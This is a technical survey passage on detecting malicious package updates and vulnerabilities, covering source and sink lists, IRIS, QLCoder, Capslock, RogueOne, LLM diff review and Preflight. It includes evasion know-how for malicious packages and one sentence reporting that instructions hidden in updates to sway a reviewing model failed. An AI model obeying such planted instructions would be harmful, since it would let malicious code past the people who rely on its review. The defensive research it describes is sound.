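For accidental vulnerabilities, the sources are the places where an outsider's input comes in, which differ between programs. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerabilities in Node.js packages, counts HTTP handlers as sources only for packages that receive requests. The sinks are operations that become dangerous when an outsider controls them. For JavaScript, *VIPER-MCP* (2026) lists functions such as `exec` and `spawn`, which run commands, and `fetch`, which an attacker can misuse to make a server send requests to an address they choose.

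When a reviewer is looking for malicious code, the suspect is the code's author, and the sources are whatever is worth stealing or may contain a hidden payload. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shrinks npm packages before a model inspects them. Its sources include environment variables, user and host names, file contents and functions that decode text. Its sinks include network requests, process creation, file operations and `eval`, which runs a string as code.

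| What the list is for | Typical source | Typical sink | Suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental vulnerability | Body of an HTTP request | Command execution | An outside user |
| Theft | Environment variable, key file | Network request | The code's author |
| Hidden payload | Encoded text in the package | `eval` | The code's author |

`requests.post` could appear on the first two lists, but for different arguments. A check for misdirected requests covers the address, and VIPER-MCP's JavaScript rule covers only the first argument. A check for theft must also cover the body, which carries the token. There is little reason to start a vulnerability query from `ACCESS_TOKEN`, since no outsider controls it. Some standard security queries do follow credentials, such as the one for log files, but a tool's defaults may not cover planted theft.

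Some malicious packages have a sink and no obvious source. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) counts sensitive calls in 6,239 malicious packages. Of those from 2024–2025, 12.6% made only one or two such calls, up from 5.1% in 2021. About half of these minimal packages imported only `child_process`, to run a single shell command. If the command is a fixed string, a query that requires a credential or outside input as its source finds nothing. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues avoid this by slicing backward from every sink, whether or not a listed source reaches it. A query can also treat fixed text as a source when the sink is command execution.

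### Operations with both roles

When a program reads a file, the path is a sink, because whoever controls it chooses which file the program opens, and the contents are a source, because they may include a private key. A network call is also both, because the request can carry a secret out and the response can bring code in. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues put `readFile` on both their source and sink lists. Nguyen and colleagues treat their file and network groups as both sources and sinks, and these groups make up half of the 256 functions on their list.

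File functions should count as both sources and sinks because a program may store a value in a file before sending it elsewhere. Suppose one module saves the token to a temporary file and another later uploads that file. The tracer reports one flow from the environment to a file and another from a file to the network. Neither flow looks alarming, since many harmless programs save settings and upload files. If file functions had only one role, the tracer would miss one of these flows. With both roles, it finds both flows but must still connect them by working out that they involve the same file.

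The source and sink roles should belong to arguments and return values, as in the IRIS format. If all of `readFile` were both a source and a sink, a program that read a settings file to find the name of a second file would appear to have a flow from a source to a sink.

### How IRIS infers the lists

People can write these entries by hand, but libraries keep changing and every project adds functions of its own. IRIS gives the job to a language model. For one project and one class of vulnerability, it works as follows:

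1. CodeQL collects the candidates. These are the external library functions that the project calls and the project's own public functions, which other programs might call with untrusted input. It also records their type signatures and any documentation.
2. The model labels the candidates in batches. For external functions, the prompt usually includes three worked examples, and the model picks out sources and sinks. For the project's own functions, it also gets information from the readme file and decides which parameters are sources.
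3. IRIS turns the labels into entries and puts them into a CodeQL query for that class of vulnerability, in place of CodeQL's own lists.
4. CodeQL runs the query and returns paths.
5. The model judges each path. It sees the code around the source and sink, and the file name and line of code for the steps between them. It must explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. If it rejects a path, it also indicates whether the source or the sink was wrong, which lets IRIS drop other paths with the same fault.

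For cron-utils, the fourth step produced eight paths, and the fifth removed five and kept the real one.

The model labels only sources and sinks, although the format also allows propagators and sanitizers. Li, Dutta and Naik leave out sanitizers because they typically don't vary for the vulnerabilities in the study. In a project with its own `redact` function, IRIS would probably report flows the project had already sanitized and rely on the last step to remove them.

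The 2024 evaluation used 120 known vulnerabilities in Java projects that averaged 300,000 lines. CodeQL found 27 and IRIS with GPT-4 found 55. The average false discovery rate, meaning the share of reported paths that did not pass through the known vulnerability, was 90.03% for CodeQL and 84.82% for IRIS. This measure is strict because it counts reports of any other real flaw as false. When the researchers read 50 random IRIS reports, 27 showed a potential attack surface. Counting those as correct lowers the rate to about 46%, but a potential attack surface may not be a real vulnerability.

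They also swapped the lists one at a time. The number of vulnerabilities found was:

| | CodeQL's sinks | GPT-4's sinks |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL's sources | 27 | 24 |
| GPT-4's sources | 36 | 55 |

Adding GPT-4's sinks without its sources made the results slightly worse, and the sinks helped only when its sources were added too. A path needs both a source and a sink, so a team that extends only its list of sinks may gain very little.

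### Newer models and general agents

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, ran IRIS again on 105 vulnerabilities from the same benchmark, with GPT-4 and with the newer GPT-5.4. They also tried two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, which search and read a repository with ordinary tools. Adding up their results for the four classes of vulnerability gives:

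| System | Found, of 105 | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 17 | 211 |
| IRIS with GPT-4 | 43 | 801 |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | 33 | 443 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 60 | 117 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 82 | 275 |

With the stronger model, IRIS was more selective and found fewer vulnerabilities. The agents did much better than IRIS without using a taint query. Some of that lead may come from memorization, since these vulnerabilities are public and the models could have seen the reports in training. The agents also tended to miss vulnerabilities in larger files, while file size hardly affected IRIS.

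The same researchers then ran the tools on recent versions of Java projects, most of them newer than the models' training data. IRIS with GPT-5.4 averaged 22 warnings per project, of which 79% were false. Claude Code averaged 5, with 82% false, and Codex 1.5, with 32% false. Codex also labelled the warnings as true or false, so its lower false rate is somewhat suspect, although the researchers agreed with 94% of the labels they checked by hand.

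Another experiment by Li, Jiang and colleagues suggests that lists still matter. They took 50 memory leaks in C programs and gave the tools a list of each project's own functions that allocate and release memory. With the list, CodeQL found 28 leaks instead of 3, Codex found 45 instead of 34, and Claude Code, the strongest agent in the study, found 48 instead of 40. A memory leak isn't a taint flow, but to find either, a tool has to identify which of the project's functions perform the sensitive operation.

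### Writing queries from vulnerability reports

IRIS fills in lists for a fixed query, whereas *QLCoder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has an agent write the whole query, including sanitizers and additional taint steps. The agent starts from a published vulnerability report and the versions of the project before and after the fix. A query succeeds if it compiles, reports at least one path through the changed code in the vulnerable version, and reports no path through that code in the fixed version.

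The agent, Claude Code with the Sonnet 4 model, drafts a query using two main tools. A CodeQL language server completes names and flags syntax errors, and a searchable database holds documentation, example queries and syntax trees from the project. After at most 50 turns, a validator runs the draft on both versions and returns the compiler's errors, the number of matches and specific incorrect paths. The agent then revises the query, for up to ten rounds in all.

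In one case, a storage server parsed XML from a request without disabling a feature that lets the document load outside resources. The query needed the request body as its source and the parser's `readValue` as its sink. It also needed steps for the way the program builds the parser, and a sanitizer for the setting that disables the feature. Without that sanitizer, the query would keep reporting the code even after it was fixed.

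QLCoder succeeded on 94 of 176 vulnerabilities, or 53.4%. On a subset of 20, it succeeded on 50%, compared with 10% for Claude Code without the extra tools. A query cost $2.90 and took about an hour on average. On the 130 vulnerabilities that all three systems could attempt, QLCoder's queries detected 80%, against 35.4% for IRIS and 20% for CodeQL. This last comparison favors QLCoder, because it is given the vulnerability report and the fix, while IRIS and CodeQL search without them.

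QLCoder is better understood as a way to turn past incidents into permanent checks. A reviewer could run the resulting query on every later change to catch the same flaw if it returns, or on other projects to look for similar flaws. Wang, Li and colleagues reported that a single query found two previously unknown bugs in two other repositories. The same process might work on a malicious release and the clean release before it, but their evaluation covers only vulnerabilities.

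### Checking what a model infers

A mistaken specification often fails silently, because the query still compiles and runs, and its empty result can look like evidence that the code is safe. Nazari, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) designed Merlin, the system presented in *Generating Complex Code Analyzers from Natural Language Questions*, around this problem. Merlin uses a language model to turn a plain-language question into a CodeQL query. Before writing the query, the model writes a small piece of code that the query should flag. If the finished query finds nothing in that code, the model writes a looser query to diagnose the failure.

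One question was where Java code compares two arrays with `equals`. The first query that compiled matched only arrays whose type was named `int[]` and found none of the three comparisons in the test code. A looser query printed the types that occurred, and the model corrected its mistake. Over 182 questions, GPT-4o alone recovered an average of 2% of the locations that established analysers flagged. Documentation raised this to 16%, compiler feedback to 31%, and tests with looser queries to 62%. Most of the questions concern coding errors rather than taint, but an empty result is just as misleading for taint.

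A test shows that a query can find something, but not that an entry is right. Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026), in *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, prove one kind of entry correct, the summary of how taint passes through a function. A model proposes the flows, and a checker then tries to prove that no others exist.

In an example from Kishor and colleagues, a Go function receives a request and a logger, and returns an error. The proposed model contains a single flow, from the request to the logger. The checker must rule out three others: request to error, logger to error, and logger to request. The first two are ruled out because the error is always a constant. For the third, the checker works out what the functions called inside must not do, then tries to prove that they don't do it. Kishor and colleagues tested 97 proposed models from six large Go projects and proved them sound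 for 93% of the functions covered. The proofs assume that the program has no data races, reflection or unsafe memory operations.

There is no comparable proof that a function is sensitive. For example, whether a server should receive a token depends on what the project is for, and the code may not make that clear. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes sources and sinks based on documentation, commit history and function names. The system then checks those proposals against facts from the program. Automation probably can't go much further before someone who knows the project has to review the results.

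### Wrappers and unlisted functions

Projects often wrap library calls in their own functions. Suppose `send_report` calls a project function `deliver`, which calls `requests.post`. If the tracer has the code of `deliver`, it follows the record through that function to the listed sink. It misses the flow if it can't follow the record into `deliver`, or if `deliver` ends in a library call that nobody listed.

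VIPER-MCP's list partly covers this by including names that developers tend to give such helpers, such as `runCommand` and `executeCommand`. Matching names takes little work, but it catches unrelated functions with the same name and misses helpers with other names. A more reliable rule is to treat a function as a sink if one of its parameters reaches a listed sink. The system can apply this rule repeatedly until it finds no new sinks, and store the results for each dependency.

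Searching the text for likely names has the same weakness. In a Linux source file of more than 17,000 lines, a function allocated a message with the kernel's own `nlmsg_new` and returned early without releasing it. Li, Jiang and colleagues found from the session logs that Codex and Claude Code both searched for allocation functions but failed to identify `nlmsg_new`.

A search for partial paths finds an unlisted function because the trace of a credential stops at the call to it. The analysis can report every such stop for the most sensitive sources, and a person or a model can then classify each function once. Credentials should reach few functions, so there should be few to classify. Sofaer and colleagues depend less on a list of sinks because they compare a package's data flows before and after an update.

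### The cost of a broad list

Adding everything that might matter can create many false reports, because each wrong source can pair with every sink it reaches. According to Li, Dutta and Naik, a few hundred entries can produce thousands of paths. In the 2026 tests by Li, Jiang and colleagues, wrongly classified program points, such as a harmless call labelled as a sink, caused 63% of the 5,896 false reports across all the tools. The share was 88% for IRIS with GPT-4, 55% for IRIS with GPT-5.4, and 16% for CodeQL with its built-in lists.

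A review system can use a broader list of sources and sinks than a scanner that raises alarms, because it keeps only the paths that touch the change, and a false path uses some tokens rather than a developer's afternoon. But the amount of code it can pass to the reviewer is still limited. When a package file is too large, the tool by Noirot Ferrand and colleagues can fall back on the three units with the most sources and sinks, and they found that it missed malicious code because the unit containing it ranked fourth. The more ordinary operations a list includes, the higher large harmless libraries will rank by this count.

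One compromise is to start with a short list of sinks. *PoCGen* (2025), which writes exploits for known vulnerabilities in npm packages, first tries CodeQL's own sinks. If it finds no path, it tries a longer list, and then has a model guess the sink. PoCGen can treat an empty result as a failure because the vulnerability is already known to exist. A reviewer doesn't know whether a change contains a vulnerability, and most changes don't, so widening the list after every empty result would bring back most of the noise. It makes more sense to widen it only for changes that touch credentials, network code or the build.

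### Testing a specification with planted flows

A team can test its lists by adding harmless flows to a copy of the repository and checking that the tracer reports them:

```python
def planted_flow():
    value = os.environ["PLANTED_VALUE"]
    deliver({"note": value}, "https://example.invalid")

def planted_control():
    deliver({"note": "fixed text"}, "https://example.invalid")
```

The theft query should report the first function and ignore the second. Nobody runs this code, the value is a dummy, and the address belongs to a reserved domain that leads nowhere. Using the project's real `deliver` tests both the wrapper and the entry for the library call underneath. The second function is a control, needed because a query that flagged every network request would also report the first. Merlin's loop could accept such a query because it stops as soon as a query finds something in the test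 code.

With 40 sources and 60 sinks there are 2,400 pairs, but 100 tests are enough to exercise every entry. The team can test each source with a sink that already works, and each sink with a source that already works. Each barrier needs two more tests, one with a flow that passes through the cleaning function and one with a flow that bypasses it. The team should rerun all the tests whenever the lists or the tool's version change.

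Someone other than the author of the lists should write the tests, because a person who forgot a library when writing the lists will probably forget it again. Even then, the tests cover only what somebody thought of. Past incidents help fill this gap because their flows came from real mistakes and attackers. A team can set some incidents aside while it writes the lists, then count how many the analysis detects with the finished specification.

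## Capability analysis and comparison of code versions

Capability analysis needs only a list of privileged operations and a call graph, which is less than taint tracking needs. It determines which of those operations each function or package can reach, regardless of the data involved. Ordinary programs have many capabilities, so the list for one version is little help in judging whether the code is safe. Comparing the lists for two versions is more useful, because it can show a reviewer where the program's behaviour has changed.

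### How Capslock finds capabilities

Google (2023) released Capslock, a command-line tool for Go, to show developers what the packages they import can do. A data-analysis package, for example, should not normally need network access.

Capslock builds a call graph of a package and its dependencies, then marks the privileged functions in Go's standard library. In Google's documented scheme, a capability applies to a whole library package unless an entry for an individual function overrides it. Everything in the `os` package counts as `OPERATING_SYSTEM` by default, but `os.Chown`, which changes a file's owner, counts as `FILES`. Other capabilities include `NETWORK`, `EXEC` for running other programs, and `READ_SYSTEM_STATE`, which covers environment variables.

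A function also gets the capabilities of everything it may call:

$$\mathrm{caps}(f)=\mathrm{own}(f)\ \cup\bigcup_{g\,\in\,\mathrm{calls}(f)}\mathrm{caps}(g)$$

Here own(*f*) contains the capabilities assigned to *f* itself, and calls(*f*) contains the functions it may call. A backward search of the call graph from each privileged function finds every caller that should get that function's capability. An entry can also mark a function as safe, which stops the search at that function. This can hide a capability, just as a barrier can hide a taint path, so such an entry deserves the same scrutiny.

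Capslock's report includes an example call path for each capability. Google's *Examples* shows one from an analysis of Capslock's own code, a path of six functions from `main` to `Cmd.Run` through which Capslock can start other programs. A machine-readable version of the report gives the file, line and column of each call.

In a Go version of the token program, ignoring whatever the libraries do internally, the added line would change the result as follows:

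| Function | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `load_token` | `READ_SYSTEM_STATE` | `READ_SYSTEM_STATE` |
| `build_record` | none | `READ_SYSTEM_STATE` |
| `send_report` | `NETWORK` | `NETWORK`, `READ_SYSTEM_STATE` |

### What a capability leaves out

After the change, `send_report` can read the environment and use the network. It would have the same two capabilities if it read a logging preference from the environment and then sent a harmless report. Only a taint path would show that the function sends the token itself over the network.

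Capabilities also pass only from a function to its callers, so `build_record` never gains `NETWORK`, although its result ends up in a network request. If `job` had already held the token and the author had added `"token": job.token` instead, no function would have gained a capability, but a taint query could still have followed the token from the environment to the request.

Capability analysis works better than taint tracking on malicious packages that only run a fixed shell command, because most taint queries have no source to start from in such packages. Capslock would report `EXEC` for a Go package of this kind, whatever the command was.

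Capability analysis can report call paths that can't run, as taint tracking can. Google's *Caveats* describes a function that reads a file only if one of its parameters is true. The analysis still assigns the `FILES` capability to a caller that always passes false, because it assumes that every block of code in a function may run.

### Saving a baseline

Google's *capslock-git-diff* (2025) lists the capabilities that packages gain between two revisions of a repository. git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026) runs Capslock's analysis and lets a project commit its current capabilities to a lock file. Later runs compare the code with that file and fail if a new capability appears, printing the call path that leads to it. If the project accepts the change, someone updates the lock file.

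The result depends on how finely the tool divides the program. By default, capcheck compares packages and reports any that gain a capability. If `settings`, `records` and `reporting` are separate packages, it would report `records` and `reporting` after the token change. If their three functions are in one package, it would report nothing, since that package could already read the environment and use the network. Comparing individual functions would catch the change in either case, but the lock file would be much larger and change more often.

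The choice of capabilities to watch also matters. The capcheck documentation suggests that most projects should ignore the noisy ones and watch five, including `EXEC` and calls into C code. Neither `NETWORK` nor `READ_SYSTEM_STATE` is among the five, so a project following this advice would miss the token change at any level of detail. The advice suits someone worried about dependencies that start running programs. To catch credential theft, a project needs to watch reads of the environment and files as well.

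An author can make the check pass by updating the lock file in the same change as the code. A review system should therefore compare the new code with the lock file from the main branch and show the reviewer every entry the author has added.

Results also vary by operating system, because Go can include different files in the build for each one. A check that runs only for Linux may miss code that exists only in the Windows build. A project can address this gap by keeping a separate baseline for each platform it supports.

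### The Go, Java and Rust versions

According to Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do*, the tool's Go version is its most mature. It analyzes source code and resolves calls by variable type analysis, which finds the types of object each variable may hold. If the code calls `writer.write()`, the call graph links that call only to the `write` methods of types that `writer` could hold.

The Java version reads compiled bytecode, so it can check a dependency whose source code is unavailable. By default it uses class hierarchy analysis, which considers every class that fits the declared type of the variable on which a method is called. A program that only writes to files could therefore appear to reach the network because another writer class does. In *JCapsLock*, the developer serj says the tool is not ready for production and tells users to expect false positives.

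The Rust version is experimental and reports on a whole program, so it doesn't show which dependency brought in a capability. Harvey explains in *Measuring Least Privilege* that its static analysis can't examine the C library that Rust programs use to reach the operating system. The developers therefore ran the test suites of Rust's compiler and standard library and recorded the system calls each function made. The resulting map is imprecise and can't, for example, distinguish a call that checks whether output goes to a terminal from one that changes the state of the system. The tool can also record system calls while a program runs, which avoids this problem but covers only the code executed in that run.

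When the Go version of Capslock reaches code it can't follow, such as C, assembly or another program, it reports that as a capability. A comparison will therefore show newly added code of this kind, even though the tool can't determine what the code does. However, Capslock gives no warning of data races, which can make a Go program do almost anything.

### Why a change is more telling

In August 2022 an attacker copied thousands of GitHub repositories and added code to the copies. The added code appeared to send out the user's environment variables and run any script sent back. In Google's test, Capslock found eight capabilities in the Go version of this code. When run on its own code, Capslock finds six of those eight. The page for one Go module on deps.dev, Google's site about open-source packages, lists 97 places with network access and 141 with file access.

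New capabilities are much rarer. McClintock and Dethridge, in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev*, report that 9% of Go packages can run other programs through a dependency, but fewer than 2% of version updates add any capability at all. Bayes' rule shows why the rarer signal is stronger:

$$\text{odds}(\text{malicious}\mid\text{signal})=\text{odds}(\text{malicious})\times\frac{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{malicious})}{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{harmless})}$$

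A signal that occurs in 9% of harmless cases can multiply the odds that a case is malicious by at most 11, while one that occurs in 2% can multiply them by up to 50. If one update in 10,000 were malicious (an invented figure) and every malicious update added a capability, about one in 200 of the updates that added a capability would be malicious. That rate justifies reading those updates first, but not blocking them.

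Some malicious updates add no new capability. In *GoLeash*, Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella (2025) planted data-exfiltration code in the packages of five large Go projects, including Kubernetes. They compared Capslock with their own tool, which monitors a running program and attributes each system call to a package. Of the 288 packages that both tools could analyse, comparing the capabilities Capslock reported exposed the planted code in 176 (61%), while the monitor exposed it in 284. Cesarano and colleagues attribute Capslock's misses to gaps in its call graph and to broad capability categories. For example, `FILES` covers both reading and writing, so a package that already reads files gains no new capability when it starts writing them.

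Their experiment also shows the value of keeping packages separate. The monitor caught none of the 653 planted thefts when it used one list of permitted operations for each application, and 648 when it used one for each package. It raised no false alarms, but this means little because the researchers built its lists from the same workloads they used in the test.

### Comparing the results of behaviour queries

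Froh and colleagues compare more specific behaviours than Capslock's categories. They wrote 41 CodeQL queries covering network use, running processes, file access, obfuscated code, package metadata and code generated at run time. Some queries match a single call, and others trace a flow, such as from a fixed string to a command. Their tool works as follows:

1. It builds a CodeQL database for each of two consecutive versions and runs all the queries on both.
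2. It matches findings with the same message and file path. It ignores line numbers, so code that merely moves within a file doesn't count as new.
3. It takes every query with at least one new finding and adds up their severity scores, which range from 0 to 10. A query counts once, however many new matches it has.
4. It flags the update if the total reaches 10, so a single new finding of the highest severity is enough.

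Version 1.2.0 of the npm package conventional-changelog was a malicious update that decoded a hidden script and ran it to mine cryptocurrency. The comparison produced five new findings, including the import of Node's process module and a flow from the encoded string, through the decoding step, to a command.

The tool flagged the known malicious update in each of the nine packages that had one, along with four harmless updates to those packages. It also flagged 89 (1.4%) of 6,361 versions of 25 popular packages. The researchers assumed those versions were benign without checking them. The framework vue accounted for 36 of the flagged versions, and 13 of the 25 packages had none.

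The detection result is weaker than it looks because some of the nine updates were in the malware collections that informed the queries. The sample is also small. Even if the nine were a random sample of new attacks, detecting all nine would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 72%, at 95% confidence.

Comparing only consecutive versions can miss behaviour added over several releases, each with a total below 10. In that case, the total keeps growing when the tool compares new releases with an older one. A second comparison, against the last audited version, catches this.

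### New flows between trust domains

RogueOne, the tool by Sofaer and colleagues, flags an update if data starts to flow between two packages or system interfaces that did not exchange data before.

It first simulates both versions of a JavaScript package through abstract interpretation, which runs code with placeholder values that each stand for many possible inputs. To save time, it can skip large files that the update leaves unchanged. The simulation reduces the program to four operations: importing a package, reading a property, setting a property and calling an external function.

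RogueOne uses these operations to build an object data-flow relationship graph. Each node is an object, and each edge is either a data-flow edge or an ownership edge. A data-flow edge from one object to another means that the second object's value depends on the first. An ownership edge means that code with access to the first object can also control or read the second. Every ownership edge has a matching data-flow edge.

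RogueOne then groups the objects into trust domains. A trust domain contains the objects that come from one package or system interface, on the reasoning that anyone who trusts one object from a package already trusts its developer with the rest. Let Data(*A*) be the objects reachable along data-flow edges from domain *A*, and Owned(*B*) the objects reachable along ownership edges from domain *B*. The flows between domains are

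$$\mathrm{Flows}=\{A\to B\mid A\neq B,\ \mathrm{Data}(A)\cap\mathrm{Owned}(B)\neq\varnothing\}$$

and RogueOne flags the update if this set is not empty:

$$\mathrm{New}=\mathrm{Flows}_{\text{after}}\setminus\mathrm{Flows}_{\text{before}}$$

The following code is adapted from the paper's example, with invented packages:

```javascript
const key = process.env.SECRET_KEY;
const vault = require("secure-store");
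const board = require("public-store");

vault.key = key;
board.publish(vault.query("summary").text);
board.publish(key);                          // the added line
```

Leaving aside the fixed string, there are three trust domains: `process`, `secure-store` and `public-store`. Setting `vault.key` puts the key in both `process` and `secure-store`, which creates a flow in each direction between them. The first call to `publish` creates a flow from `secure-store` to `public-store`. The added line creates a flow from `process` to `public-store`, which the old version did not have, so RogueOne flags the update.

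A harmless update can add a flow without adding a new pair of domains. In another example from the paper, a program already saves data from a web library to a file, and an update makes it save the library's error messages too. Both versions contain a flow from the web library to the file system, so RogueOne ignores the change. It also analyses dependencies where it can, and ignores those that could not carry data anywhere new. This prevents many alarms about new dependencies that only calculate something and return it.

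Sofaer and colleagues tested RogueOne on 341 updates, each to a different package. They presumed that the 300 updates from popular and randomly chosen npm packages were harmless. The other 41 were known to be malicious.

| Setting | Malicious updates caught, of 41 | Harmless updates flagged, of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 31 (75.6%) | 14 (4.7%) |
| Paranoid | 38 (92.7%) | 120 (40%) |

The settings differ in how they treat fixed values such as strings and numbers. The default puts all of a package's fixed values into one trust domain. If the package already passes any fixed string to a web page, passing it a new one creates no new flow, even if the new string contains an attacker's address. Ten malicious updates in the tests were in packages that already had the flows the attack needed. The default setting missed all ten, and they were all or nearly all of its misses. The paranoid setting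 gives each fixed value its own domain, and it caught eight of the ten. The analysis failed on the other two because of complicated loops in unrelated code.

The token program could have the same problem. If its reports already included an environment variable, such as a region name, the flow from the environment to the network would exist before the change, and adding the token would not create a new one. A reviewer can recognise this case because the old version already has the flow, and a taint query specifically for credentials would cover it.

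The paranoid setting flags so many harmless updates mainly because ordinary edits change fixed values, including log messages and file names. Checking a false alarm usually took the researchers no more than two minutes. At the rates in the table, a project with 500 dependency updates a month would get about 24 false alarms with the default setting, which would take under an hour to check, and 200 with the paranoid one, which would take nearly seven hours. A system that uses the flagged flows only to choose code for a model could tolerate the paranoid setting's false alarms more easily.

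### Models that read the difference between versions

A language model can also analyse the difference between two versions directly. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, from the RAID 2025 security conference, Wyss, Tassio and colleagues first condensed each update. Their tool standardises the variable names and layout of both versions, removes the code they share, and compares what remains. This reduced the average input from about 546,000 tokens for a whole package to 25,000. A model then generated an explanation of whether the update was malicious, and a small classifier turned that into a verdict.

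| System | Malicious updates caught, of 46 | Typical updates flagged, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46 | 8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 46 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46 | 75 |
| RogueOne, default | 39, with 2 errors | 124, with 160 errors |

The models also detected all 163 malicious copies of well-known packages, but these seem to come from a single campaign that ran similar mining scripts, so they add little evidence. The 46 updates were public incidents that may have been in the models' training data, although standardising the code makes memorised text harder to recognise. The classifier was also trained on the models' answers for all 46. The low false-alarm rate is more convincing because it comes from 2,000 varied updates.

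Wyss and colleagues then ran GPT-4o on new updates to popular packages for almost three months. Of 29,880 updates, it analyzed the 7,661 that changed code or scripts and fit in its context window. It flagged seven, and the researchers found nothing explicitly malicious in those seven. The test therefore shows that the number of alarms is manageable, but not how many attacks the model would catch.

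Skipping updates that change no code also leaves a gap, because adding a dependency can change what a package does. The researchers expect to catch a malicious dependency when it is updated, but a new package may take time to become popular enough for their filter to include it. A capability comparison covers the dependency's code immediately.

All three models could miss a malicious update if its parts were far apart in a large diff and its values took indirect routes. GPT-4o missed it only when both conditions held. The signs of such indirect routes are chains of assignments with no practical purpose and ordinary strings that the program assembles from fragments. Data-flow analysis is a natural check because it follows a value through any number of assignments, however far apart. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably miss less. Hiding instructions to the model in the update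 did not work, and every model treated them as a sign of malice.

### Comparing what each version does when it runs

Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues (2026), in *Preflight*, compare versions of Python packages by running them, and only through the functions that a particular application uses. A model writes a short program that calls those functions, and Preflight runs it with each version in a restricted container. It records network addresses, reads of sensitive environment variables, file writes and new processes. For an application *A*, a new version *Pᵥ* and an old version *P_b*, the result is

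$$\Delta_A(P_v,P_b)=F(P_v,A)\setminus F(P_b,A)$$

where *F* is the set of behaviours that Preflight observed.

Preflight was tested on four real attacks. One was on LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, and put malicious code in the part that runs a proxy server. Preflight classified the update as malicious for an application that used the proxy and clean for one that used only the client. The clean verdict is useful to the owner of the second application, but it doesn't mean the package is safe for anyone else.

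Preflight also classified the other three attacks as malicious, though the evidence for one of them, DurableTask, is weak because there was no earlier version to compare and two of the three suspicious addresses belonged to the test container itself. In two of the attacks, the malicious behaviour appeared only when the test program called the relevant function, not when the package was imported. Preflight raised no false alarms on the 100 harmless packages, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

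### What the reviewer should read first

If a package gains a capability, the call path to that capability must contain a new call, or an old call that can now run a different function, unless the tool or its settings have changed. The reviewer should start at that call and read on to the privileged operation. This is especially helpful when the change only raises a dependency's version number, because similarity retrieval then has almost nothing to match. The new call is probably inside the dependency, but capcheck attaches its alert to the path's first line in the project's own code, and that line may not have changed. The review system should therefore give the reviewer the rest of the path too.

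The call path doesn't show what data is involved, so the next step is a taint search. The search should go forward from the returned value if the new capability reads something, such as an environment variable, and backward from the arguments if it sends data or runs a command. For the token, the capability comparison leads to the new call in `build_record`, and a forward search from that call leads to `requests.post`. When a new flow crosses trust domains, RogueOne also records the object where the domains meet, and the reviewer needs the code that creates that object as well as the code at both ends of the flow.

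The reviewer should also see what the package is for and which capabilities it had before. According to Capslock's documentation, a mismatch between a package's purpose and its capabilities is a reason to look closer. For example, an image-resizing library that starts running other programs needs an explanation, but a deployment tool that does so may not.

If the comparison finds no new capabilities, the reviewer should still read the diff. A package that already handles credentials and uses the network can start stealing tokens without gaining a capability. For such packages, the system should compare individual functions and trace the credentials whenever the code changes.

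## Turning traced paths into a reviewer's context

A tracer produces a list of program locations, but a model can't judge a flow from locations alone. The review system has to retrieve the code at each location, choose how much surrounding code to include, and leave out whatever doesn't fit in the model's context.

### Assembling the context

1. Anchor on the change. Map each added or edited line to its nodes in the graph, and look up deleted lines in the old version's graph.
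2. Trace backward from those nodes to the sources and forward to the sinks.
3. Collect the paths. Join the backward and forward halves, and discard combinations whose calls and returns don't match.
4. Add the guards that apply to each step, and any definitions the reviewer needs, such as the constant that holds an address.
5. Merge overlaps, so that a function on several paths appears once.
6. Rank the paths.
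7. Fit the result to the token budget, cutting from the bottom of the ranking.
8. Present the code in the order in which the value moves, with file names and line numbers.

Suppose the token program is part of a larger project. A long function in `main.py` calls `send_report` and takes `url` from a configuration file. `archive_record` also calls `build_record`, writes the record to a local file, and passes it to a function that the program picks at run time. `show_status` prints only `record["status"]`.

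The added line in `build_record` is the anchor. The backward trace ends at the read of `ACCESS_TOKEN`, and the forward trace reaches both the network request and the file write. A field-sensitive tracer ignores `show_status`. With invented token counts and a budget of 280, the assembly goes like this:

| Action | Change in tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|
| List the functions on both paths separately | 115 + 130 | 245 |
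| Merge the shared `load_token` and `build_record` | −70 | 175 |
| Add imports and the line that sets `url` | +45 | 220 |
| Add locations, labels and unresolved steps | +90 | 310 |
| Replace `archive_record` with a one-line note | −40 | 270 |

The reviewer then receives the diff and this context:

```
CHANGE   records.py:8, one line added
FLOW 1   environment value -> network request

1. settings.py:4-5
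     def load_token():
         return os.environ["ACCESS_TOKEN"]

2. records.py:4-9 (contains the changed line)
     def build_record(job):
         return {
             "job": job.name,
             "status": job.status,
             "token": load_token(),
         }

3. reporting.py:5-8 (request runs only if job.finished)
     def send_report(job, url):
         if job.finished:
             record = build_record(job)
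             requests.post(url, json=record)
   main.py:31   url = config["report_url"]

FLOW 2   environment value -> file write, archive.py:14 (code omitted)
NOT RESOLVED   archive.py:15 passes the record to an unknown function
```

### Ranking paths under a budget

The ranking should start with the sensitivity of the source and the sink, so that a credential going to the network comes before a user name going to a log. Each pair of source and sink should get one path before any pair gets a second. Otherwise, a hundred variants of one harmless flow could fill the budget.

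Because paths share code, the cost of adding a path *p* depends on the set *S* of code already chosen:

$$\mathrm{cost}(p\mid S)=\text{tokens in } p \text{ that are not in } S$$

Paths should be ranked by how sensitive their flows are, with token count used only to break ties. Ranking by value per token favours short paths, and an author who spreads a behaviour over many functions creates a long one.

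*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) ranks facts from a code graph partly by how close they are to a sink. In one typical batch of files, the graph had about 1,600 functions and 10,700 calls, and the blocks given to the model averaged 2,415 tokens. None of the blocks hit the size limit, so the tests don't show how well the ranking works when facts have to be left out. Under a tighter limit, ranking facts individually could drop the credential read, because it is farthest from the sink. A safer method is to rank whole paths and shorten the functions in the middle of each one.

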